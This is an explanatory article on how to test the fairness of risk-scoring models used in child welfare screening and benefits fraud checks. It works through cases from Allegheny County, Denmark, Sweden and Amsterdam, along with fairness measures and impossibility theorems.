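# Testing the fairness of risk-scoring algorithms in child welfare and public benefits

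## How child welfare agencies and benefits offices use risk scores

A risk score is a number from a statistical model, used to rank children, families or applications by how likely a chosen outcome is. Child welfare agencies use risk scores to help decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. Benefits offices use them to pick out applications for public assistance that may contain fraud or mistakes. Both have more cases than their investigators can examine, so they use the scores to put cases in order.

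Developers build risk-scoring models from records of past cases. They choose one recorded event to predict (the target outcome) and fit a model to find which facts in the files tended to come before that event. Testing such a model for fairness means checking whether its mistakes, and the decisions staff make with its help, burden some groups more than others.

### From a phone call to foster care

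A child welfare case begins with a referral, a report to the agency that somebody may be abusing or neglecting a child. Some callers, such as teachers and doctors, are mandated reporters, who are required by law to report their suspicions. Others are relatives or neighbours, and some callers don't give their names.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe what happens next in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh. State staff first sort each referral by what the caller alleges. If the allegation meets the legal definition of abuse, the county must investigate. The county can choose whether to investigate the rest, which make up about 85% of the referrals in their data and mostly allege neglect. For these, a call screener reads the allegation,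 looks up the family's history and recommends whether to investigate, or "screen in", the referral. A supervisor reviews the recommendation.

An investigator then visits the home, talks to people such as teachers and relatives, and may gather medical information. State law allows 60 days for this. Within that time, the investigator and a supervisor decide whether to open a case. If they do, a social worker may monitor the family regularly, or the family may receive services, which can be voluntary or mandatory. The most serious step is removal, in which a court orders the child into foster care. This can happen during an investigation or long after a case has opened.

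Of nearly 80,000 neglect referrals between January 2010 and September 2019, county staff screened in 44%. At least one child was removed from home within three months in 5.4% of all referrals and 9.2% of those screened in. These figures imply a removal rate of about 2.4% among the referrals that staff turned away, presumably because another report soon followed.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

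Allegheny County added a risk score to the screening step in August 2016 and has been the field's standard example since. Rhema Vaithianathan led the team that built the tool, and Emily Putnam-Hornstein was a member. Both also co-wrote the 2026 study, which matters when weighing its findings about the tool's effects.

The screener enters everyone connected with the referral, and the tool pulls their records from the county's Data Warehouse, which links files from many public services. The model uses past referrals and earlier dealings with child protection, court and jail records, and information from the child's birth record. It covers the child, parents, other household members and the alleged perpetrator. The tool estimates the chance that, if the county investigates, a court will order the child's removal within two years, and converts this estimate to a score from 1 (lowest risk) to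 20 (highest). Every child in the home gets a score, but the screener sees only the highest one.

The developers did not include race as an input, but the scores can still reflect race because other records can act as a proxy, or stand-in, for it. For instance, if the police arrest members of one racial group more often, a jail record carries some information about race.

The outcome the tool predicts has also changed. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the first version drew on nearly 77,000 referrals and some 800 pieces of information, and predicted both removal and a further referral. The county later stopped predicting further referrals because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Allegheny County's undated page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm,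 but the model predicts removal, which is a court's decision and may not match whether the child is harmed.

For some referrals, the screener does not see the score. Under the rules in force in April 2024, a score of 18 to 20 with at least one child under 16 in the household triggered a "high-risk protocol", and the software set the decision to screen in by default. A score of 1 to 12 with every child aged 7 or older triggered a "low-risk protocol", and the default was to screen out. The county has changed these cut-offs over the years. An earlier low-risk rule required a score below 11 and no child under 12, and it initially applied to only 4% of referrals.

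Supervisors can override either default, and the department reports that they regularly do. An early study it cites found that they rejected about a quarter of the tool's mandatory screen-ins. During the period that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied, screening out a high-risk referral required a supervisor's explicit approval, while screening in a low-risk one did not. The score has no direct role after the screening decision. Investigators and later caseworkers never see it, although it affects which families they meet.

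Other agencies use risk scores during an investigation. New York City's child welfare agency runs its model on day 10. According to *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (New York City Office of Technology & Innovation, 2025), the model predicts substantiated allegations of physical or sexual abuse within the following 24 months. The agency handles about 50,000 investigations a year, and a quality assurance unit has time to check about 3,000 of them, which the model selects. Reviewers look for gaps in the required work and follow up with the field office to get them fixed. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores. Los Angeles County also uses its model during investigations, to show supervisors a family's history and risk indicators earlier.

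### From a benefits application to an investigation

A benefits case starts when a person fills in a form about their income, savings, household and address and attaches documents. A caseworker compares the answers with other records available to the office, such as tax or payroll data, and either decides the claim or asks for more information. Some applications go to an investigator, who may ask for bank statements, interview the applicant or visit the home to see who lives there. The investigator may find fraud, an honest mistake or no problem, and the office then pays, corrects or refuses the claim. Offices run similar checks on people who already receive benefits and may demand repayment if they find fraud or a mistake.

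Benefits offices use risk scores to choose which applications to investigate. A model is trained on earlier applications to predict the findings of investigations. It then ranks new applications, and the office sends those at the top for a closer look. Amsterdam built a model of this kind for welfare applications and tried it on live cases. A wrongly flagged applicant may wait longer for money needed for rent, whereas a family wrongly flagged by a child welfare tool is visited by an official who asks about the children.

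### Counting right and wrong flags

A score leads to action only after someone picks a threshold, the score at or above which the agency treats a case differently. Allegheny's threshold for the high-risk protocol is 18. Once a threshold is set, each case falls into one of the four cells of a table called a confusion matrix, depending on whether the tool flagged the case and whether the target outcome later occurred.

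The example below uses 1,000 hypothetical neglect referrals. The 54 removals are based on the 5.4% rate in the Allegheny data. The split between flagged and unflagged referrals is also hypothetical, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | A child removed within three months | No child removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 40 (true positives) | 160 (false positives) | 200 |
| **Not flagged** | 14 (false negatives) | 786 (true negatives) | 800 |
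| **Total** | 54 | 946 | 1,000 |

The 5.4% is the base rate, the share of a group for whom the target outcome occurs. When it is this low, even a fairly good tool produces mostly false alarms. The imaginary tool here flags 40 of the 54 referrals that led to a removal, about three in four. But 160 of its 200 flags are wrong, because referrals without a removal outnumber those with one by more than 17 to 1.

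Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. If the agency lowered it until the tool flagged 350 referrals, the tool might catch 48 removals, but the false positives would rise to 302. Someone at the agency has to decide whether eight more catches are worth 142 more needless investigations, because that can't be calculated.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate, which here is how common removal is in a group. If removal were half as common in a second group, and the tool caught the same share of removals and wrongly flagged the same share of everyone else, about one flag in nine would be correct, compared with one in five in the first group. This causes much of the trouble with fairness formulas, because the groups people want to compare often have different base rates.

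In the table, a false positive means only that the child was flagged and no removal followed. The child may still have been in danger. Which mistake does more harm also depends on what the agency does with a flag. Another New York City model ranks families already receiving preventive services by their risk of applying to a homeless shelter, and the agency uses it as one way to find candidates for 100 housing vouchers. A flag from that model may bring help, so its mistakes do the most harm to families it misses.

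### How far the tools had spread by late 2026

Few agencies have adopted predictive risk models in the ten years since Allegheny County began using one. The Administration for Children and Families, which oversees federal child welfare funding, reported in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) that most agencies still depend on manual tools, in which a worker answers set questions and adds up fixed weights. StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* (December 2025) counted only a handful of state and local users of predictive models, including New York City and Los Angeles County. New York City's register for 2024 lists its model as in use, and Allegheny describes its own in the present tense, which suggests that it is still in use too. Safe and Stable Futures, an advocacy group that wants more states to adopt the tools, also lists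 three Colorado counties, Northampton County in Pennsylvania and a statewide system in Idaho.

A 2022 Associated Press investigation raised questions about the tools' reliability and their potential to entrench racial disparities, and noted that Illinois had dropped its model. In 2023 the US Justice Department was reportedly scrutinising Allegheny's tool, according to Nextgov's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026). The county replied that the evidence pointed to smaller racial disparities in screening.

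On 13 November 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14359, *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families* (2025). It directs the Secretary of Health and Human Services to expand states' use of predictive analytics and artificial intelligence to recruit and keep foster carers, match them with children and spend federal money well. The clause does not mention using these tools to decide whom to investigate.

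The Administration for Children and Families read its task more broadly. *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, published in May 2026, cited the order and mentioned diverting low-risk families and flagging high-risk cases. According to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*, ten jurisdictions won grants of roughly $600,000 each: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Their three-year projects were due to start on 30 September 2026. Some will help sort hotline calls, while others deal with foster placements or caseworkers' paperwork. Alex Adams, the agency's head, described them all as "decision support, not decision making".

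*Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), the agency's grant notice, required applicants to explain how they would promote transparency and community trust, recalibrate the model, check their risk thresholds and let staff override them. The agency also expects grantees to involve families in design and oversight. The instructions for describing an applicant's experience mention "bias mitigation" and "explainability", but the scoring criteria include neither term. They do list "ethical and equity considerations" as one of nine items under organisational capacity. An applicant could earn as many points for joining the administration's foster care initiative as for its whole evaluation plan.

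The notice does not require grantees to report error rates by racial group or to tell families their scores. The agency also bars grantees, as far as the law allows, from spending the money on diversity, equity and inclusion activities, including research. It is unclear whether a table of false positives by race would count as such research, so a cautious grantee may choose not to produce one.

If a grantee makes that table anyway, and its chosen fairness formula gives the same result for Black and white families, the model can still fail the tests that families, courts and the public apply. A mother whose home has been visited by an investigator may want to know why the agency picked her family and how she can correct a mistake in the file. A judge may want reasons that a score from 1 to 20 does not supply. The public may look at who ends up in the system. In Allegheny County, about half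 of referrals involve a Black child, while 13.5% of the population is Black, and equal error rates would not by themselves change that.

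## Checking what the model is trained to predict

Apart from simple counts of whom a tool flags, fairness measures compare its scores with the agency's record of the target outcome and treat that record as the truth. If the record is skewed against one group, a model can reproduce the skew and still get a perfect result on these measures, so evaluators need to check the target outcome before they look at error rates.

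Suppose callers refer 10,000 children from each of two groups, and 1,000 children in each group have suffered harm. The agency removes 500 children in Group A and 800 in Group B. Developers train a model to predict removal and calibrate it so that each predicted risk matches the actual removal rate in both groups. Its predictions will average 5% in Group A and 8% in Group B, although 10% of the children in each group have suffered harm.

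A flawless version of the model would flag exactly the 1,300 children whom the agency removes, so it would make no mistakes in either group when tested against the removal records. Its accuracy when tested against harm would depend on how many of those children had suffered harm. The table shows two possibilities for Group B, assuming that all 500 removed children in Group A had suffered harm.

| | Group A | Group B, if all 800 had suffered harm | Group B, if only 500 had |
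|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmed children the model misses** | 500 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| **Unharmed children it flags** | 0 of 9,000 | 0 of 9,000 | 300 of 9,000 |

If all 800 suffered harm, the agency is protecting Group B's children better than Group A's. If only 500 did, it is taking 300 Group B children from their homes without cause. The removal records are the same in both cases, so no one can determine which is true by applying a fairness formula to them.

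Two separate problems can distort the records. An outcome is mismeasured when the event used as a proxy for harm, such as removal or an investigator's finding that an allegation is substantiated, doesn't match the actual harm. Selective observation occurs when the agency sees outcomes only in the cases it chose to investigate, and it would remain a problem even if investigators made no mistakes.

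### Removal as a stand-in for harm

Allegheny County's public page describes its score as a likelihood of harm, but the tool predicts court-ordered removal, as Rittenhouse and colleagues make clear. A child can suffer harm that never comes before a court, and one court may remove a child whom another would have left at home with support.

According to a report Allegheny County published in 2019, the developers stopped predicting further referrals for several reasons. A high score could reflect repeated calls from relatives in a custody dispute. Referral was also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so predicting it tended to over-represent Black children. Staff found the calls with high referral scores less convincing as cases to investigate, and those scores added nothing to the removal model's ability to identify children treated in hospital for injuries.

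Removal comes later in the process and is harder to trigger with a phone call, but it is still a decision made by officials. The developers concede there are "valid concerns" that the tool may predict how the system responds to a family rather than the underlying risk to the child.

Predicting harm directly is difficult. *Understanding the mechanism of racial bias in predictive risk models* (Dinh, 2021), a dissertation that Vaithianathan co-supervised, describes a US tool that scores newborns so that an agency can offer their families support. The tool's developers had no ready data on abuse and neglect. Deaths were harder to model than removals from the home because they were rarer, at about 6 per 1,000 children against 18. The developers also preferred removal because they could predict it more accurately. That is a weak reason, since a consistent bias is easy to predict. If caseworkers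 reliably remove more children from poor families, a model with access to records linked to poverty will predict removals accurately.

A model trained to predict an outcome closer to actual harm can also fail. *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* (Keddell, 2019) describes a tool from Eckerd Connect and its commercial partner, Mindshare Technology, that rated a child's risk of death or severe injury within two years. The tool rated 4,000 children's risk at 90% or higher, yet missed children who came to serious harm.

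The most important question for fairness is whether the gap between removal and harm differs by race. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite older studies suggesting that doctors may be more likely to report possible abuse when a child is Black and to overlook it when a child is white. They also cite newer work suggesting that real differences in maltreatment, linked to poverty, probably explain most of the racial gap in contact with the system. A group may face more harm because it is poorer, and officials may also overstate the difference, but removal records alone can't show how much each contributes.

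### The cases nobody investigated

To build the second version of Allegheny's tool, the developers extracted 82,211 records, each covering one child in one referral. They trained and tested the model on the 45,801 in which staff had screened the child in for investigation. The other 44% were not investigated, so what an investigation would have led to is unknown. Leaving them out is better than counting them all as safe, but it assumes that, if investigated, these children would have had the same outcomes as screened-in children with similar records. That assumption could fail if screeners also act on information that isn't in the files, such as how a caller described the situation.

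Selective observation can mislead a model even when investigators find every case of harm in the families they investigate. The same two groups each have 1,000 harmed children among 10,000 referrals. In Group A, screeners send 4,000 referrals to investigators, who find 800 harmed children, or 20%. In Group B, screeners send 6,000, and investigators find 900, or 15%. A model trained on these cases would rate Group A as riskier. Group B looks safer because screeners sent its families to investigators more readily, including many in which no child had been harmed. Selective observation can therefore hide unfair treatment of the group that an agency investigates most.

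Tests of the finished tool have the same gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a screened-out referral as a missed case if a child in it enters foster care within six months. If a child is harmed but doesn't come to the agency's attention again, the decision to screen out the referral counts as correct.

Keddell argues that child protection records are a poor sample of abused children, because much abuse goes unreported and because surveillance and personal bias affect which families people report. Abuse is also hard to define, so the decisions recorded in the data vary with the people making them. A model trained on these data may pick out features that are associated with being reported, or with having a report substantiated, but have little to do with abuse. Keddell accepts that many of these criticisms also apply to human decision-makers, but argues that the problems are harder to see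 and dispute once they are inside an algorithm.

The argument covers how bias can enter, but doesn't measure how much does. Part of it is also weaker when applied to a screening tool, which only has to rank families that somebody has already reported. But Allegheny's model uses past referrals as inputs, so a family that neighbours and officials watch closely can build up a longer record than a similar family they leave alone.

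### When a score affects its own test

Once staff start using a score, their response to it can help cause the outcome they later use to judge it. In a hypothetical county that assigns scores at random, staff investigate 80% of high-scoring referrals and 40% of low-scoring ones. By the end of the year, 9% of investigated referrals and 2% of the others have led to a removal, regardless of score. This means that 7.6% of high-scoring referrals have led to a removal, compared with 4.8% of low-scoring ones, so the scores appear to predict removal even though they were random.

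Comparing removal rates only among investigated referrals would reveal the lottery, because the rate would be 9% for both high and low scores. With a real tool, though, this comparison reintroduces the problem of selective observation.

Allegheny's investigators never see the scores, so this feedback loop works there mainly through which families they visit. The tool's second version was trained on referrals made up to July 2014, with outcomes followed until July 2016, the month before the county first introduced the tool. The tool could not have influenced those records, but it could influence later records used to update it. An evaluator should ask which years the training data cover and what staff could see at the time.

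### The hospital test

The developers have compared risk scores with records the agency doesn't produce, in response to the criticism that the scores only predict the agency's behaviour. *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (2020), by Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, linked data on 47,305 referred children with records from Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh and compared children in the top 5% of risk scores with those in the bottom half.

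Among high-scoring children, 14.5% had an emergency or inpatient visit for an injury, compared with 4.9% of low-scoring children. The rates were 2.0% and 0.2% for injuries associated with abuse, and 1.0% and 0.1% for suicide attempts or self-harm. The researchers used cancer as a placebo test, since abuse doesn't cause it, and found no link between cancer and the scores.

This is good evidence that the scores carry some information about harm, but the results by race are less reassuring. The county's 2019 report compares high-risk referrals (roughly, those scoring 18 to 20) with all others, separately for Black and non-Black children. In the odds ratios below, 1 means no link with the high-risk label, and 1.41 means the odds of a visit were 41% higher for high-risk referrals.

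| Reason for hospital visit | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The high-risk label predicts injury less well among Black children. This pattern would appear if removal records overstated the danger in some Black families, but it could have other explanations. Although the report describes no strong correlation with cancer overall, among non-Black children the label's link with cancer is about as large as its link with abusive injury, and the 95% confidence interval for the cancer link (1.16 to 2.43) excludes 1. Some families with long county records may also have worse health or use this hospital more, which could explain part of the link with injuries too.

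Injuries are an incomplete measure too. Most of the referrals that Allegheny's screeners decide on allege neglect, which may never lead to a hospital visit. In *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants Prior to Child Abuse*, a study of infants on public health insurance, 70% had no documented injury before a diagnosis of maltreatment. Doctors also decide whether an injury looks like abuse, so counts of abusive injuries may share the racial bias found in doctors' reports. Counts of all injuries avoid that problem but include accidents.

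### The Danish audit

A Danish tool called Decision Support had several of these faults. Its developers took inspiration from Allegheny and tried the tool on 208 cases in two municipalities between November 2018 and February 2019. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024), in *Failing Our Youngest*, obtained the tool's formula through a freedom of information request, but not the training data, code or evaluation results. They reviewed the developers' method and then used the formula to score invented children, changing one fact at a time where they could.

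The developers trained the model on about 120,000 reports to social services. They labelled a child as maltreated if, within 180 days of a report, the child went into care, the authorities received a severe report or the municipality began a preventive measure. Under Danish law, preventive measures range from foster care to practical help at home and places in youth clubs, and the documents don't make clear which counted. Hansen and colleagues argue that a youth club place is not a sign of maltreatment. They also point out that families who pay for help privately don't appear in the data, and that poorer municipalities tended to use more of these measures.

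Severe reports were part of both the label and the inputs. A report alleging physical or sexual abuse, a crime by the child, or substance abuse by a parent raised the score. Reports of the same types also counted as maltreatment in the label, so the model was partly predicting reports from other reports.

The audit also found that the developers standardised the variables before setting aside 30% of the data for testing, so information from the test cases leaked into training. An earlier version of the tool had an AUC of about 0.75, which means it would rank a randomly chosen maltreated child above a randomly chosen other child about 75% of the time. Hansen and colleagues expect the tool's true performance to be lower. The leak itself probably made little difference, because the averages used to standardise the variables came from so many reports that they would hardly change without the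 test cases.

The treatment of age is much more serious. In the published formula, each extra year adds about 0.011 to the raw score. Marking a report as physical or sexual abuse adds about 0.148, roughly the same as 13 years of age. On the final scale of 1 to 10, a newborn whose parents have a reported substance abuse problem gets a 6, a 12-year-old with one report for skipping school gets a 7, and a 17-year-old who has never been reported gets an 8. The 17-year-old is an artificial case, because the tool is meant for children who have been reported, but the tool was built to compare cases like the other two. In the pilot, it gave a 1 to a two-year-old referred for suspected neglect, while the social worker had put the risk at 9.

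Hansen and colleagues attribute this largely to the data. Danish social services receive more reports about older children, and young children may be unable to tell anyone about abuse. The training data also left out children without a report, whose inclusion could have taught the model that most teenagers are fine.

Oddly, the formula also slightly lowers the score for a foster placement in the past year but raises it for one in the past five years. Each score from 1 to 10 is designed to cover a tenth of cases, so a 10 means only that a child's predicted risk is in the top tenth, though a social worker might think it means the child is almost certainly in danger.

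Danish social workers, unlike Allegheny's investigators, would see the score while deciding what to do. If a high score led one to start a placement, that placement would count as a correct prediction. Social workers in the pilot changed their own ratings in 21% of cases after seeing the tool's, so this could happen. Without outcome data, Hansen and colleagues could not show how many children the tool would score wrongly. The tool's developers have since built a new version, which they describe as unbiased by gender and ethnicity, but Hansen and colleagues found no published evidence for that. Legal doubts had halted further pilots by the time the audit was published.

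### Checking a random sample

Benefits offices can largely avoid selective observation by investigating some claims at random. Every claim then has the same chance of being checked, whatever its score, so the office can estimate how often each group makes mistakes. A child welfare agency can't easily do the same, because sending investigators to randomly chosen homes would impose the intrusion that screening is supposed to limit.

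Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used both random selection and a machine learning model to choose which claims for temporary parental benefit to investigate. The benefit pays parents who miss work to care for a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* analyses 6,129 of these investigations from 2017, 1,047 chosen at random and 5,082 by the model. Lighthouse Reports got the data from a supervisory body after the agency refused to release them.

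In the random sample, women made mistakes no more often than men, but the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select a woman as a man. Among people whose claims were correct, it wrongly flagged women at more than 1.7 times the rate for men. An agency that checked only the people the model selected would have noticed little disparity, because flags on men were right only 1.08 times as often as flags on women.

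The random sample is fairly small, however, with about 460 men. If a fifth of their claims contained mistakes, the estimate would have a margin of error of nearly four percentage points either way, so a modest difference between the sexes could go unnoticed. In an older randomised experiment on the same benefit, *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (Engström, Hesselius and Persson, 2007) estimated that 19% of women's use in spring 2006 was excessive, compared with 28% of men's.

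The agency later wrote its own fairness procedure, which also used the random sample. A group failed the first step only if its share of the model's selections was at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differed by more than 30 percentage points. When Lighthouse Reports applied the procedure to the 2017 data, the gap between women and men passed. The agency did not dispute the newsroom's findings but argued that a wrongful selection was no disadvantage because a human investigator made the final decision.

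Random sampling does not correct a mismeasured outcome. To estimate the amount of fraud, the agency had caseworkers check a random sample of claims for days it had paid in error. The caseworkers did not establish whether parents had meant to cheat, but the agency classed every claim with two or more wrong days as fraud. By that definition, nearly a quarter of the claims with mistakes were fraudulent. With a cut-off of four days, the figure would have been just over 6%. Amsterdam's welfare model also relied on a label that involved caseworkers' judgement.

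Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry into the parental benefit model in June 2025, and the welfare agency stopped using the model that summer. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case in November without deciding whether the model had been lawful. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the welfare agency said it had stopped in order to assess whether the model complied with the European Union's AI Act. It had no plans to bring the model back, partly because employers now send it data on absences, which show more directly whether a parent missed work.

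## Computing the statistical fairness measures and choosing among them

Amsterdam's welfare department trained a model called Smart Check to flag applications that were "investigation worthy". The department admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. Even assuming the labels were all correct, the first version of the model looked biased against non-Dutch applicants by some measures and against Dutch applicants by another.

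Amsterdam's Smart Check scored each application on 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, but not nationality, gender or age. Applications scoring above 0.56 went for further investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results by group. Data protection law stopped the city from handing over individual records, so the city ran the newsroom's tests itself and returned the totals. It couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier figures, which is a reason to give small differences little weight.

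### The measures and what they show in Amsterdam

This table scales the published percentages to 10,000 applicants in each group.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged, worth investigating (true positives, TP)** | 3,536 | 2,088 |
| **Flagged, not worth investigating (false positives, FP)** | 1,768 | 1,370 |
| **Not flagged, worth investigating (false negatives, FN)** | 2,435 | 2,614 |
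| **Not flagged, not worth investigating (true negatives, TN)** | 2,261 | 3,928 |

Lighthouse Reports doesn't list the base rates, but they follow from two figures it does list. Wrongly flagged people were 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants who didn't need investigating. Those who didn't need investigating were therefore 17.68 ÷ 43.88, or 40.3%, of all non-Dutch applicants, which leaves a base rate of 59.7%. The same calculation for Dutch applicants (13.70 ÷ 25.86) gives a base rate of 47.0%.

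Six fairness measures are commonly used or relevant here. Each requires its formula to give the same result in every group. N is the number of people the tool scored in a given group.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Whose interest it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Statistical parity** | (TP + FP) ÷ N | Does the tool flag the same share of each group? | Groups that officials already watch closely |
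| **Calibration** | People with score s and the outcome ÷ people with score s, for every s | Does a given score go with the same risk in each group? | Staff who act on scores, and people who want equal scores to bring equal treatment |
| **Predictive parity** | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | Is a flag equally likely to be right in each group? | The agency, which pays for wasted investigations, and people who get flagged |
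| **Equal false positive rates** | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | Do people without the outcome run the same risk of a flag? | People who have done nothing wrong |
| **Equalised odds** | The false positive rate, and also FN ÷ (FN + TP) | Are both kinds of mistake equally common in each group? | The same people, plus anyone hurt by a missed case |
| **Equal false positive share** | FP ÷ N | Does each group bear the same amount of wrongful flagging for its size? | The group as a whole |

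Applied to Amsterdam's counts, they point in different directions.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share flagged** | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| **Share of flags that were wrong** | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| **False positive rate** | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| **False negative rate** | 40.8% | 55.6% | Depends on what a miss does |
| **False positive share** | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |

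Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the model was 1.7 times as likely to flag a non-Dutch applicant as a Dutch one. But a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch, so an official who looked only at the flagged files would conclude that the model was too hard on Dutch applicants.

It is harder to tell whether the false negatives favored Dutch applicants. An applicant whose mistake goes unnoticed avoids an investigation, but the city may later demand the money back. *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's public entry on the tool in its Algorithm Register, lists preventing such debts as one of the tool's purposes. By that measure, the model served Dutch applicants worse.

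Checking calibration requires the outcome rate at every score, which the counts don't include. A rough version treats the flag as a score with two values. Among flagged applicants, 66.7% of non-Dutch and 60.4% of Dutch cases were worth investigating. Among unflagged applicants, the shares were 51.9% and 40.0%. The rate was higher for non-Dutch applicants in both comparisons, so on this rough test the model was too lenient with them. The full scores could still be calibrated. Suppose one group's flagged members all score 0.6, while half of the other group's score 0.6 and half score 0.9. If the scores are calibrated, flags will be right 60% of the time in the first group and 75% in the second.

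All these results depend on the accuracy of the labels. Suppose caseworkers had misjudged one in ten of the non-Dutch applicants whose flags were labelled correct, while the labels for Dutch applicants were accurate. The share of wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants would rise from 33% to 40%, and the one measure that favoured them would no longer do so.

The base rates are also much too high to be typical of Amsterdam's applicants. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only around 7% of people. If 7% of non-Dutch applications were worth investigating and the model's error rates stayed the same, about nine in ten of its flags on those applications would be wrong. Predictive parity and false positive share both depend heavily on how common the outcome is among the people tested, so an evaluator should compute them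 on a sample that resembles the ordinary flow of cases.

### Why the measures disagree

A single equation connects the measures. It uses four quantities for each group:

- p is the base rate.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags. It equals 1 minus the false negative rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.
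- FPR is the false positive rate.

Correct flags make up p × TPR of the whole group. They are also a fraction PPV of all flags, so the tool must flag p × TPR ÷ PPV of the group in total. A fraction 1 − PPV of those flags is wrong. Dividing the wrong flags by the people without the outcome, who are 1 − p of the group, gives:

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR**

The equation gives 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 0.439 for non-Dutch applicants in Amsterdam and 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 0.259 for Dutch applicants. Both results must match the published false positive rates, and they do, because the equation follows from the definitions of its terms. It holds for any method of sorting people into two groups, including a caseworker's intuition.

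If the city improved the model so that, in both groups, two in three flags were right and it caught half of the cases worth investigating, the last two terms would be identical for the two groups. The first would still be 1.482 for one and 0.888 for the other, so the false positive rates would be 37% and 22%. No adjustment could equalise these rates without changing either the share of flags that were right or the share of cases caught in at least one group.

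Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. Among the 6,150 defendants in the data, all from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

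Her general result is that if two groups have different base rates and a tool satisfies predictive parity, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. An exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, since its false positive rate is zero in every group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone picks a threshold. Their first condition is a strict form of calibration, in which 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 must have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. The second is that people without the outcome must have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for people with the outcome. All three can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the available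 facts allow perfect prediction.

If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. If x is the average score of people without the outcome and y is the average for people with it, then p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups but p is not, the equation can hold in both only when y is 1 and x is 0, which means everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

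### What the theorems leave open

These theorems only rule out making every gap exactly zero. An agency can still shrink several gaps at once, as two hypothetical changes to Amsterdam's model show. People often misread the theorems to mean that reducing one disparity must make another worse. Lighthouse Reports did so when it wrote that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition".

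In the first, the city cancels a random quarter of the flags on non-Dutch applicants. In the second, a better model catches 80% of the cases worth investigating in each group and has false positive rates of 20% for non-Dutch applicants and 17% for Dutch applicants. The figures are the gaps between the two groups, in percentage points.

| Gap in | First model | A quarter of non-Dutch flags cancelled | More accurate model |
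|---|---|---|---|
| **Share flagged** | 18.5 | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| **Share of flags that were wrong** | 6.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| **False positive rate** | 18.0 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| **False negative rate** | 14.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **False positive share** | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| **Outcome rate among people not flagged** | 11.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |

Cancelling flags at random cuts the false positive gap by more than half without widening the gap in wrong flags or in the share flagged, which Lighthouse Reports had called impossible. It is still a poor policy, and it widens the gap among people who weren't flagged. The more accurate model narrows all six gaps, but it is unclear whether the city could have built such a model from its 15 facts.

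In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value that two groups could have, on a grid of whole percentages. The count rose from 3,640 when the groups had to be exactly equal on each measure to 199,314 when they could differ by up to ten points on each. With a tolerance of five points, they found many workable combinations as long as the groups' base rates were less than 20 points apart. Amsterdam's base rates were about 13 points apart and close to 50%, where there were the most combinations.

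This doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who also proved an approximate version of their theorem. The closer a tool comes to meeting all three conditions, the closer the groups' base rates must be to equal or the tool's predictions to perfect. A five-point tolerance is loose enough that a tool can meet all three with somewhat unequal base rates and imperfect predictions.

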